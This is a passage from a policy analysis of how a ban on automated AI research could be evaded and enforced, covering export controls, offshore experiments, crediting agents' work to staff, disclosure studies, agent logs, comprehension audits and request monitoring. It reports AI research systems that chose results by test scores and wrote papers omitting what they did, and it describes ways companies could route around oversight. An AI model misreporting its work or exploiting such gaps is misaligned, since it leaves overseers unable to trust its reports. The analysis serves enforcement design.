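### Whether more researchers can replace missing chips

AI agents could give a foreign laboratory thousands of extra researchers but not extra chips to train models on. Whether the extra researchers would be enough depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

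They measure the elasticity of substitution. If it is well above 1, more of one input can make up for less of the other. If it is near 0, additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments. In the simpler of their two models, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that when salaries rose by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, companies used about 2.6 percent more computing per employee. Chips had become much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies had bought many more of them.

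The other model counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. Each of these experiments has come to need more computing, because the best models keep growing. With this model, the estimated elasticity was -0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. The data do not show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, and for every company and year, Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research took a third as much computing as training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

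Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also consider the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that better software alone could not set off a runaway acceleration if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and automated research might improve these predictions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as developers have enough training compute to use them. Even a great leap in algorithms would then bring limited gains until the developer bought more chips.

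For the company in the running example, the dispute comes down to how small a useful test can be. Suppose its full training run takes 10^25 FLOP. If tests at a thousandth of that size are reliable, each takes eight H100s about 36 days, and a partner with a few such servers could do useful work. If the tests have to be a tenth of the full size, each would take the same eight chips ten years, and the partner would need about 1,000 chips to finish one in a month.

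The company can also get around the bottleneck by dividing the work by size. Agents abroad would try hundreds of ideas on small models, and employees at home would run the few large tests. The law in the example allows people to do AI research, so the large tests could stay at home, where the company has enough chips. A shortage of computing power abroad protects a ban only if the law also covers those tests.

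### Chinese companies and rented American chips

The United States has dealt for several years with companies that use technology in a third country because they cannot get it at home. Since October 2022 it has required licenses for selling the most advanced AI chips to China. The rules also apply outside the United States. They cover chips that a factory in Taiwan makes with American technology, and require American citizens and companies to get a license before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

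Despite these rules, a Chinese company rented the same chips abroad. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four of its engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. The company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a data center there, and the engineers planned to train a model on them and take it home.

A year later, Representative Josh Gottheimer was still complaining that China could "dodge our export controls by simply renting what they can't buy". According to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the bill he and a Republican colleague introduced in June would have let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The bill would mostly have protected companies that wanted to help.

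The department went further in November. BIS (2026), the bureau that administers the controls, described its new rule as a way to keep companies from circumventing them through data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips have needed a license since November 19 if they are for a data center that provides "significant" computing to a company with its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if only the company's ultimate parent is based there, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the requirement by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

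The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt, though the exporter has to report the sale. Much of the new scrutiny falls on third-party data centers (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had used such loopholes for years.

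A ban on automated AI research has the reverse problem, because it has to stop domestic companies from using foreign computers. The test based on the ultimate parent would work here too, since a law could treat an experiment by any subsidiary, anywhere, as the parent's own. If the United States belonged to the agreement, it could also attach conditions to its chip exports, so that a data center in a country outside the agreement would lose its supply of chips if it ran restricted research for companies from member countries.

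The American rule is less useful against small experiments because it applies to "significant" computing, and a single server with eight chips probably would not qualify. It is also harder to apply to chips that buyers already have than to new ones. The rule came four years after the original controls. Companies could have rented chips throughout that time, which is long enough for a foreign laboratory to finish many projects.

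### China's draft controls on models

On October 16, 2026, China published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of prohibited and restricted exports, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would completely prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. It also covers chip design and large computing clusters, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

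The draft treats using a model differently from transferring it. The controls would cover a company that installed a restricted model on servers abroad. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use the model through a programming interface, which lets their software send it requests over the internet. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with Chinese state television gave the same explanation and extended it to websites and mobile apps.

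This makes sense for keeping the model itself from foreign competitors, but it would be a poor design for a ban on automated research, because a foreign laboratory does not need to own the agent that does its research. It could send its code and results to a model in China and receive the next experiment to run, without any restricted technology leaving the country.

An inspector could find records of remote access in the supplier's own country, because the supplier's servers hold the foreign laboratory's requests. The supplier can also cut the laboratory off. Once somebody has downloaded a model, the supplier has no record of its use and cannot withdraw access. A country that wanted to keep its models out of foreign research would therefore need rules for both remote access and downloads, and for open models it would have to act before their release.

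China and the United States treat remote access in opposite ways. The American rule now restricts remote access to chips because the computing is what is valuable. The Chinese draft allows remote access to models because users do not receive the model itself. Automated AI research depends on both the agent's work and the chips' computing, so a rule that covers only one of them leaves a gap.

### The dispute over virus research in Wuhan

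Both governments were regulating products, which have a location. The United States has also tried to restrict a kind of research that was partly done abroad. From October 2014 to December 2017, it paused funding for gain-of-function experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) was then funding EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit in New York, to study coronaviruses in bats. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China through a subaward. Researchers there gave a bat virus called WIV1 the spike proteins of related bat viruses, to find out whether the related viruses could infect people.

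In 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth whether the pause applied to this work. EcoHealth replied that nobody had shown WIV1 to cause disease in people, and that there was no reason to expect the combined viruses to be more dangerous. NIH accepted this on the condition that EcoHealth would stop and report it if any of the combined viruses grew more than ten times as well as the original. In a later experiment, mice with a human receptor became sicker from one of the combined viruses than from WIV1.

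NIH said the pause had never covered the work, because the definition depended on what researchers could expect in advance and the result was unexpected. The policy that replaced the pause covered only enhanced versions of pathogens likely to spread widely and cause serious disease in humans, and NIH said these bat viruses did not qualify. But NIH accused EcoHealth of failing to report the result promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in a 2018 progress report, and that the data measured the amount of genetic material in the mice, not how well the virus grew.

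Critics such as the molecular biologist Richard Ebright read the same definition the other way. In their view, anyone who puts new spikes on a relative of the SARS virus to test whether it infects human cells can reasonably expect that some combinations will do so better than the original. In 2024 NIH's deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, told Congress that the agency had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the generic sense of the term, though not in the sense of the regulations. (The viruses in these experiments were too different from the one behind COVID-19 to have been its source, so this dispute is separate from the one about the origin of the pandemic.)

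The pause applied to federal money wherever the grantee spent it, but the foreign location made the facts hard to check. NIH depended on reports from EcoHealth, which depended on the Wuhan institute. When NIH asked for the laboratory notebooks in 2021, it did not get them and could only stop paying. The government has since barred the institute from its funding for ten years and EcoHealth for five. In May 2025 a presidential order ended federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and in other countries without adequate oversight. The order depends more on where an experiment takes place than on a prediction of its result.

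A ban on AI research would face the same argument, since nobody can tell in advance which few of 200 changes to a training method will help. But a company that pays a foreign partner to test all 200 expects some of them to succeed, so a funding rule should apply to the purpose of the whole program. The rule would also have to cover private money, which the American pause did not.

### Trade limits in older treaties

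Environmental and weapons treaties have dealt with non-parties mainly by limiting trade with them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required its parties to stop importing those chemicals from non-parties and later to stop exporting to them. The parties also agreed to ban imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-party could avoid these limits by showing that it met the protocol's standards. Many observers credit these measures with persuading reluctant countries, including South Korea, to join. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the protocol.

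The protocol's drafters saw that factories could also use the chemicals without leaving any in the product. Electronics makers, for example, cleaned circuit boards with them, and a customs officer cannot tell from a clean board how it was cleaned. The protocol required the parties to study whether they could ban imports of such goods, and in 1993 they decided that a ban was not feasible.

A better training method from a country outside the agreement raises the same difficulty. Testing the finished model would not normally reveal where the method came from, because the model does not contain the experiments that led to it. The company could also learn the method in a conversation, so there would be no shipment to inspect.

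The Chemical Weapons Convention bans parties from transferring the most dangerous chemicals on its lists to non-parties, and since 2000 it has also banned transfers of the next category. It also requires each party to make its criminal law apply to its own citizens anywhere in the world, so a German chemist who makes nerve gas in a country outside the convention commits a crime under German law.

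For AI research, such a rule would cover an employee who moves abroad to lead the project or directs it during a visit. It would deter more if the project needed many experienced people, as a weapons program does, but a foreign laboratory using AI agents, which have no citizenship, might need only a handful of local staff. The main target would still be the company's own staff, so the law would have to specify that directing agents in another country counts as doing the research.

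### Non-parties in the MIRI treaty

The most extensive measures are in the MIRI treaty discussed earlier, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-parties. They could sell non-parties other advanced chips, which might be adapted for AI, only if the treaty's agency authorized and tracked the sale. Parties would also have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent the development of superintelligence in non-party countries.

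If there is credible evidence that a non-party is working toward superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, parties could take "protective actions". These would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centers. The draft requires them to be necessary and proportionate.

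A government would be very unlikely to bomb a building to stop someone from testing a cheaper training method on eight chips. A strike would be disproportionate, and the evidence would be thin, because a country outside the agreement would not have to admit inspectors. Small clusters are difficult to find even in countries that cooperate. The threat of a strike is more believable against a large data center, which the ban on chip sales would also make hard to build. Barnett expects hardware controls to do little to stop the small experiments, since rival states probably already have enough chips for them.

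Small experiments abroad would still weaken the treaty in member countries. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. To stay equally strict, the treaty would have to lower its limits at the same rate, which would take its threshold for monitoring a cluster from 16 H100-equivalents to about half a chip in three years. At the slower rate that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct, about 2.1-fold a year, the threshold would fall to just under two chips. Methods published by a non-party would weaken the treaty in this way even if no company in a member country had paid for the research.

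MIRI's answer is to get nearly every country to join the agreement. It expects the United States and China together to have enough influence to achieve this. Without worldwide enforcement, an agreement between those two might last only a couple of years before another country caught up.

Countries could also leave the agreement. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents or make them unusable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends only four months for an agreement among NATO members and China, because developers have built a frontier data center in about that time, and members would want to respond if an outsider did so. A shorter notice period makes joining less risky, but it also means a member could legally host the research sooner. MIRI's requirement to give up larger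 clusters would reduce this danger for large experiments, although the departing state could keep its smaller clusters.

The most useful provision against imported methods would have inspectors check that medium-sized domestic training runs use only approved methods, for example from a whitelist. An unfamiliar method would count as evidence of restricted research. Inspectors may not be able to tell from a finished model how it was made, which is the problem that defeated the Montreal Protocol's drafters, but they can tell from the training code, which developers would have to submit before such runs.

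### What stays at home when the experiments leave

If the company pays a laboratory in a country outside the agreement to find the cheaper training method, most of the project still takes place in member countries, as the table shows.

| Act | Where it happens | Rule that could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal and writing the agents' instructions | At home | A ban on supervising or assisting the research |
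| Paying the laboratory | At home | A funding ban that includes private money |
| Sending training code and data | Across the border | Export controls on technology |
| Running the agents | Wherever their supplier hosts the model | The ban itself if they run at home |
| Training small models to test ideas | Abroad | Limits on chip sales; criminal law for citizens who take part |
| Receiving the method | At home | None of the rules above, unless it is part of a banned purchase |
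| Testing the method at full scale and using it | At home | A whitelist of approved methods |

The law in the running example would cover very little of this. The company's staff could legally set the goal, pay the bill and run the final test. Running the agents is the only step that might break the law. If the agents run on a server at home and send their experiments abroad, a court could decide that the research takes place at home, since that is where the agents choose what to try. The company could avoid this question by having the laboratory use a model hosted in its own country.

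The national law would change this if it adopted the wording of Article VIII of the MIRI treaty and banned companies from funding, procuring, supervising or facilitating the research. A company would then commit an offense at home before the first experiment started, and prosecutors would have contracts, bank transfers and messages as evidence. American law has long treated bribery in a similar way. A company that pays a foreign agent knowing that the agent will bribe an official is guilty even though the bribe changes hands abroad. The national law would also have to extend these bans to controlled research, which Article VIII leaves companies free to move abroad.

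A ban on funding foreign research is weaker when the company pays after the research is done. A foreign laboratory might do the research at its own risk and then sell the result. If companies in member countries regularly bought such results, other laboratories would have good reason to produce more. The law could forbid these purchases too, but it would have to distinguish them from ordinary software licenses and company takeovers.

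If a foreign laboratory publishes its method, companies in countries inside the agreement can learn it without having funded, supervised or bought anything. A ban on reading foreign research would be unenforceable and would cut scientists off from much harmless work. The authority could then only control the method's use in large training runs. It would have to judge each method by its effect on a model, because it could not find out whether people or AI agents abroad had discovered it.

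## Crediting AI-produced results to human researchers

When a training method comes from abroad, an authority may never learn whether people or AI agents discovered it. When the method comes from a domestic company, the authority can ask, but the company can name an employee as the discoverer. Crediting an employee helps the company evade the rules only where people may do research that AI systems may not, as in the running example, or where a bill's restrictions depend on how independently the AI acts. It does not help under Article VIII of the MIRI treaty, which also covers research by people.

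### What a signature shows

Suppose a company's agents test 200 changes to the training method overnight and keep five. In the morning a researcher reads the summary, approves the changes and signs as the author. Her signature means she is responsible for the result, much as a chief executive signs accounts that other people prepared, but it does not show who thought of the five changes or decided how to test them.

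AI can do most of the work on research that a person approves. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that this person does not have to understand the work. A law that accepted approval as proof of human research would therefore count all the work Claude led as human.

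### What authors disclose

Scientific journals have been asking authors about AI use since 2023, but few authors have disclosed any. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025 and the AI policies of 5,114 journals. About 70 percent of the journals had a policy, and nearly all of these policies let authors use AI if they declare it.

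He and Bu estimated the amount of AI-generated text mainly from abstracts, using a statistical method based on the words language models favor. Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 1,000 abstracts written by people and 51 of every 1,000 written by a model. If it appears in 11 of every 1,000 new abstracts, the best guess is that models wrote a fifth of them. The real method combines many words. It works for large groups of papers, but it cannot show that a model wrote a particular abstract or distinguish a model that polished a paragraph from one that wrote it.

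The estimated share rose steeply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and it rose about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. He and Bu also searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 for a statement that the authors had used AI for writing. Only 76 papers, about 0.1 percent, included one. By the first quarter of 2025 the disclosure rate had reached 0.43 percent, but the estimated rate of use was still about 40 times as high, which implies roughly 17 percent. The gap may be somewhat smaller, because the search covered only the methods and acknowledgments sections, and a few journals collect disclosures in cover letters or submission forms.

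Machine learning conferences, where authors present the kind of research a ban would cover, receive far more disclosures. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found a disclosure in 64 percent of the 19,525 ICLR 2026 submissions they collected. ICLR is a leading machine learning conference. At EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, 40 percent of accepted papers had one.

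Most of these statements concern uses that hardly anyone objects to. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5 percent mentioned editing the paper and 16.1 percent mentioned code. Mohapatra and Pruthi also found 95 unrelated submissions with an identical statement that the language model had played no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design. An AI-text detector classified that statement as AI-generated.

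For 2026, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* for 2027 is more specific. Every paper needs a section on AI use, and authors must disclose whether AI proposed hypotheses, designed experiments, implemented methods or interpreted results. Disclosure is only recommended if AI suggested experimental parameters, wrote code or found the research topic. Neither list mentions running the experiments. An agent that spent a night testing settings for a training method could fall largely under the voluntary items.

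Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read the statements in 160 papers submitted under the new rule. In 61, AI had helped only with the text and similar tasks, such as searching the literature. In another 37, it had also helped with code, and 37 more reported that it had contributed to the research itself, for example with ideas or analysis. In 24 papers, or 15 percent, AI had done research work largely on its own. None reported using no AI. Most authors wrote that AI had "assisted" them, which could describe almost any division of labor.

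Authors may have good reason to be vague about their use of AI. Leysen and colleagues took 150 of the papers, changed only the statement on AI use, and had six AI reviewers rate the versions. All six gave lower ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything. Three gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an agent had planned and run the experiments and the authors had reviewed each step.

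The team then simulated a conference at which one of these three reviewers accepts the best 27.4 percent of papers. Among every 100 accepted papers, disclosing agent work led to 8 to 18 more rejections than a second review alone would have. The number depended on the reviewer and on whether it had to write a review first. The experiment did not include human reviewers. Still, if the risk of losing a conference paper tempts authors to understate what AI did, the risk of prosecution would presumably tempt them more.

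A truthful statement can also leave out what an authority most needs to know. *When disclosure rules are not enough* argues that, in scholarship generally, readers can know that an author used a model without knowing how the author checked its output.

According to *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), a bare disclosure may also make readers think worse of the work before they can judge how well the author verified it.

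### Why the prose is poor evidence

Software that detects AI-written text can check a single paper, but it makes many mistakes. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that one detector flagged only 40 percent of the papers whose authors acknowledged using a language model. The other papers may have contained too little AI-written text to reach the detector's 10 percent threshold, or the detector may have missed it. Some of the papers it flagged were most likely false positives.

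In economics, *AI and the research assistant* (2026) finds little overlap between the working papers that disclose AI use and those flagged by a detector. The detector flagged about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use, and about one in eight of the flagged papers contained a disclosure. One reason is that using a model to clean data or write code leaves no trace in the prose of an introduction.

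Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show whether AI did the research, which is what a ban on automated AI research is concerned with. A scientist who runs every experiment herself would be flagged if she had a model translate her paper from Japanese. A company whose agents do all the research can avoid detection by having an employee spend an afternoon writing up the findings without AI. The company may also never publish the findings, which leaves an inspector with only its internal files to examine.

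### What logs add to the finished paper

Those files could include the agents' logs, which record each step the agents took. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how much information such logs add to a finished paper. They studied two free systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that carry out research projects from idea to written paper. The task was to work out the hidden rule that determines which strings of colored shapes are accepted. Luo and colleagues had invented the task, so it could not have been in the systems' training data.

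The papers left out some of what the systems had done. In several runs, a system tested its method on only part of the data or on made-up data, and the paper did not always say so. The systems also chose which result to report partly by its score on the test data, which researchers are supposed to set aside until the end. Luo and colleagues checked this by reversing the test scores of five candidate results, so that the candidate with the worst training record had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 then chose that candidate in 49 percent of trials, but had never chosen it before the reversal.

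Luo and colleagues then looked at four kinds of flaw: unsuitable benchmarks, test data that leaks into training, misleading measures of success, and reporting only the best results. For each kind, they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the flaw. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged whether each project had the flaw, using either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

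| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the reviewer was barely more accurate than chance. Logs and code helped most with leaked test data, where correct decisions rose from 45.5 to 80 percent. But false alarms would be a serious problem if flaws were rarer than in this test. If 50 of 1,000 projects had a flaw, a reviewer with the error rates achieved using logs and code would catch 39 of them and wrongly flag 285 sound projects. Newer models would probably do better.

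AI systems had produced all of these projects, so the study did not test whether logs can be used to identify who did the research, but its reasoning seems to apply to that question too. A finished report has a hypothesis, experiments and a conclusion whether a human or an AI produced them. The logs might also show, for example, that an agent proposed the decisive change at 2 a.m. and that nobody opened the results until 9 a.m.

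The study also shows that such evidence is easy to alter. Leaked test data was rare or absent in the systems' own projects, so the researchers added the flaw to the code and edited the logs to match. A company that controls its own logs could do the same, so rules on record-keeping matter.

Even complete and accurate logs would have gaps. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, point out that agents' logs record searches, retrieved papers and executed code, but not how the system got from the evidence to its conclusions. The logs contain even less about what people did. A manager's claim to have suggested the decisive change over lunch could not be disproved from the logs, although a log showing that the agent proposed the change unprompted would make the claim hard to believe.

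It is easier to prove from logs that AI took part than that a person did. A legislature could respond by placing the burden of proof on the company, so that a result counts as AI-produced unless records from the time show a human contribution. This would disadvantage researchers who work out their ideas at a whiteboard, because their contributions may go unrecorded.

### The human inventor in patent law

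Patent law already requires a human inventor, but it relies mostly on what applicants declare. In Thaler v. Vidal (2022), the US appeals court for patent cases ruled that only a natural person can be an inventor. Stephen Thaler had named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor in his patent applications, so the court did not have to determine who had made the inventions.

The US Patent and Trademark Office's current instructions to examiners, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), apply the same inventorship test to every invention, with or without AI. An inventor must have conceived the invention, which means having a specific and settled solution in mind, complete enough that carrying it out would take only ordinary skill. A general goal or a research plan is not enough. AI systems count as tools, like laboratory equipment, even when they generate ideas.

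On a strict reading, a manager who told agents to halve the cost of training had only a goal, so no human conceived the method and nobody could patent it. But the USPTO presumes that the people named in an application are the real inventors. An examiner must reject an application that lists an AI system as an inventor, but otherwise will normally take the applicant's word. Thaler lost because he openly named an AI system as the inventor, and an applicant who entered his own name would probably have had no trouble at this stage.

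The guidance replaced a 2024 version that had used the test for joint inventors even where a single person had worked with AI. That test asks, among other things, whether a person contributed significantly. Rich and Borella (2025), writing on a patent law site, think that the law itself has not changed and that the new guidance only encourages examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

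Self-declaration works fairly well for patents because an opponent can later contest it. A company accused of infringing a patent can question the named inventor under oath and demand laboratory records, and a court can invalidate a patent that names the wrong people. A deliberately false declaration is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. Under a ban on automated AI research, a company that kept its training method secret would not sue anyone over it, so its competitors would have no opportunity to question its staff. The authority would have to question staff and demand records itself in every case it wanted to check.

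The conception test is also weak because it depends on whether the inventor can describe the invention in detail, which a person may be able to do after studying an agent's result for a week. The guidance allows inventors to take ideas from others and from AI, but it does not explain how an examiner should treat someone who adopts an AI system's complete solution and then describes it well.

### How a comprehension audit works

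Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly through a comprehension audit, in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent experts without AI help. No AI company has tried this yet.

The auditors would work inside the company for months, with access to its code, experiments and plans. They would select "contributions" to audit, such as a completed experiment, a change to the training method or a new dataset. A contribution is defined by its purpose and effect, and may consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs. This would make it harder to hide a project by splitting it, since the faster data loader, the numerical comparison and the fitted curve could all belong to one contribution.

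Auditors could select a contribution because it is important or new, because a team has had no recent audit, or because there are signs that people have stopped reading the agents' work. They would choose some at random. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure (0.75 to the 17th power is under 0.01). If only 5 percent would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance.

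The auditors prepare without telling the team. They then announce a meeting at short notice and question the contributors for perhaps 90 minutes, much as examiners do in a thesis defense. Contributors may use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or produce answers. They must say so if an answer rests on something they learned after they had finished the work. How much they need to know depends on the subject:

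| Required depth | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design; how the code behaves; how and why the team made its research decisions |
| Familiarity | Key findings; analysis of the results |
| Limited | The model's internal workings; root causes of its behavior |

The last row is there because nobody in the industry can fully explain why a large model behaves as it does. No contributor has to know everything, but each important aspect must have at least one contributor who can answer questions about it.

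In a fictional example from the proposal, a team fails despite explaining the overall design of its program well. The program tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. When asked what happens to a test that stops early, the team lead says the program excludes it. In fact, the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed tests, so an unfinished test could win. Nobody at the meeting knows whether this has ever happened.

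After a failure, the company must stop releasing any system that depends on the contribution, even internally, until the team has closed the gap and the auditors have verified it. A team with a smaller gap passes conditionally and gets a deadline to close it. If a unit fails repeatedly, or a failure affects a critical system, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The company may not punish individuals for what they did not know.

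Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors three months. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours on it, not counting time spent training the auditors and giving them access.

### Understanding and origin

The most obvious way for contributors to cheat is to cram before auditors question them. Bodkin and colleagues argue that contributors get too little notice to learn work they never understood, and that follow-up questions expose rehearsed answers. Contributors also have less reason to hide a gap in their understanding if nobody will punish them for it. Auditors should look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it.

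These safeguards should catch many people who pretend to understand, but not someone who has learned the material. Suppose the researcher who signed for the five changes had first spent two days studying the agents' code and reports. She could explain why each change works, what else the agents tried and where the method might fail, just as a student can explain a proof that someone else found. She would deserve to pass, although she had no part in the discovery.

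This is not a defect for the audits' stated purpose. Bodkin and colleagues want to prevent a systematic loss of human understanding, and they hold accountable whoever directed the work and accepted its results, however much of it AI did. A pass means that somebody at the company is able to notice when the research goes wrong. Some developers want to automate AI research without human inspection, but Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has yet shown AI review to be an adequate substitute. A pass would become a problem if a court accepted it as proof that people had done the research, because the company would then have an independent certificate as well as the signature.

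A failed audit would not prove that AI did the work either. The researcher may have forgotten the details, or the colleague who knew them may have left. The proposal allows a conditional pass in the second case.

The audit questions about research decisions come closest to showing whether a person or an AI produced the work. If an auditor asks why the team tried a certain change, a researcher may answer that an agent suggested it. Under the proposal, this answer doesn't count against researchers who can explain the reasoning behind the change. If the answer could lead to prosecution, researchers would prepare a different one and bring a lawyer. Using comprehension audits to enforce a ban on AI-led research would therefore probably make researchers much less candid, and the audits depend on their candor.

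A legislature could also require a company's staff to understand a new method, whoever developed it, for example before the company uses it in a large training run. The company would then gain nothing by crediting its researchers with the agents' work, and it could automate its research only as fast as its staff could understand the results. If agents produced 1,000 useful changes a month and each took a researcher two working days to understand, the company would need about 95 people just to keep up. The limit would loosen as AI systems became better at explaining their work, since the proposal restricts AI help during the meeting but not before it. Such a law would also be much weaker than a ban, because it would let the company's agents find the cheaper training method as long as somebody on the staff could explain it.

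## What inspectors could detect

A comprehension audit depends on the company letting auditors in and answering their questions candidly. A ban would also need checks that work on less cooperative companies. Scher's June 2026 paper on verifying research restrictions lists 28 mechanisms, including whistleblower rewards and automated reading of training code.

### Scher's catalog

Scher chose the 28 mechanisms from a larger set, based on precedents, related fields and knowledge of how AI research works. Eight would help find covert projects, twelve would monitor organizations that have declared themselves, five would check what declared chips are doing, and three would keep capable models and methods from spreading. Scher ranked the mechanisms within each group by informally weighing drawbacks, such as lost privacy, against benefits. The rankings rest on expert judgment because there is no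 ban under which to test the mechanisms. Scher also leaves open which research a ban would cover, although several mechanisms would become much easier or harder depending on its scope.

Inspectors would need different checks for Scher's three kinds of violator: a state with secret data centers, a generally law-abiding AI company, and rogue academics. Inspectors know where to find the company, and an agreement could require it to open its files. The main difficulty with a secret state project is learning that it exists.

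Scher concludes that secret data centers are the hardest problem. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably work best against covert projects. For declared companies, Scher prefers automated methods, such as AI systems that review code and monitor requests to other AI systems. Interviews and whistleblower programs would be easy to set up, but most checks on chips need much more research, possibly years of it. Scher is unsure how hard verification would be overall. In an earlier talk about MIRI's treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (2025), Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

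### Code review and record-keeping

In an AI-assisted code review, an AI system would read all of a company's production and research code, and perhaps its experiment logs and documents. It would report only what is relevant to the ban, for example that a program contains a new training algorithm, so human inspectors would not need to see the rest.

Reviewing the company's code is probably the best check on task splitting and generic instructions, because the pieces of a project come together there. A reviewer who finds a fitted curve inside a program that plans training runs can tell what the curve was for. Similarly, if an agent made a function faster, the code around it shows whether the function is used for a weather map or a language model.

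Inspectors would have to make sure that every piece of code went through the review, which is difficult if the company runs the computers. The reviewing system would also have to be competent, resist attempts to mislead it and not sabotage the review. The companies under inspection make many of the best systems for reading code, so to check Anthropic's code, an authority might have to use a competitor's model or its own weaker one. The code could show that the company uses a new method, but not whether an employee, an agent or a foreign partner came up with it.

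Records could fill part of that gap. Scher proposes that companies keep meeting notes, code changes and lists of computing jobs, and hand over selected records on request. This would be easier to introduce than permanent auditors but would provide weaker evidence. In one version, the company registers a digital fingerprint of each new record in a cryptographically signed ledger. If someone later changed an agent's log, its fingerprint would no longer match the one in the ledger.

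A ledger does not prevent false entries. If a researcher records an agent's idea as her own on the day it appears, the entry will always match its fingerprint. But she would have to keep the agent's log consistent with her claim, and the ledger would also contain the requests, the results and the times at which people opened them. Records of a split project are valuable because they include the plan, and records of experiments abroad include contracts and payments.

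Auditors based at the company could ask about gaps in the records as they appear. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI companies may soon get used to having outside auditors on site. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, though these auditors would not be looking for automated research.

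### Monitoring what people ask agents to do

An authority could also have suppliers screen every request to an AI agent, along with the agent's actions and output. Many AI companies already use classifiers, programs that sort requests into permitted and prohibited, to catch users who want help with things like biological weapons. Scher thinks adding AI research to the prohibited uses would be fairly easy, but proving to outside inspectors that the classifier checks every request would be much harder. The screening also covers only monitored chips, and a research project needs relatively few chips to run its agents.

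The large number of requests would also produce many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and one in 10,000 is prohibited. A classifier detects 90 percent of the prohibited tasks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would correctly flag 900 of the 1,000 prohibited tasks, along with about 100,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be right. If each flag took five minutes to review, the authority would need about 1,050 reviewers working eight hours a day. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000.

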